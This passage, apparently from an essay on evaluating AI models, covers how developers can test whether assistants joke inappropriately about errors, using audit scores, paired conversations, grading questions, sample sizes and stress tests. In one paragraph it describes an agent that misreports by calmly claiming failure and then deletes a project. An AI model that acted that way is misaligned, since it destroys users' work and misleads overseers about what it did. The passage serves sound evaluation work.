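Outsiders can run such evaluations too. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies against their developers' own guidelines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent on the constitution Anthropic had at the time, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's rules. Both models are now old, but the audit shows that an average can hide lower scores on important rules. GPT-4.1 did worse on some of these, including the one against political manipulation. If 2 percent of the cases in a test on jokes involved wrong doses, an assistant could joke about every wrong dose and still score 98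 percent.

To test how an assistant jokes after errors, the developer can insert a wrong answer into a conversation as if the assistant had given it, then have a simulated user point it out. Pairs of conversations should differ in only one respect. For example, the assistant gives the wrong museum hours in both, but one traveler is planning next month's trip and the other is outside in the rain with two children. An assistant that jokes equally often with both isn't taking into account how much the error matters to each user.

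The people or models grading the replies should answer concrete questions. Viewers in Brown and colleagues' study couldn't agree on which comedians were self-deprecating, so asking graders to name the style of humor would be unreliable. Graders can more easily agree on whether the assistant stated the error before joking, whether it gave a false cause, and how many times it apologized. If a language model does most of the grading, people should check a sample, since the model may favor the same kinds of jokes the assistant makes.

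Developers need many test conversations to check that an assistant rarely jokes about serious errors. If an assistant makes no jokes in 300 conversations about wrong doses, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent. That could still mean up to 1,000 jokes in 100,000 real conversations. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a joke, which are easy to run with simulated users.

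Short conversations would probably have missed Gemini's behavior, which came after repeated failures. To test for it, a developer could let an agent fail dozens of times at unsolvable coding tasks in a disposable copy of a project. The developer should record the agent's actions as well as its words, because an agent that calmly reports failure and then deletes the project should not pass.

The developer should also try to get the assistant to break the rules. For example, an operator might instruct it to be hilarious at all times, or a user might trade jokes with it for twenty messages and then write that their daughter has just taken the dose it recommended. The second case is one of the more important to test, because an assistant that has learned to match the user's tone may well answer with another joke.
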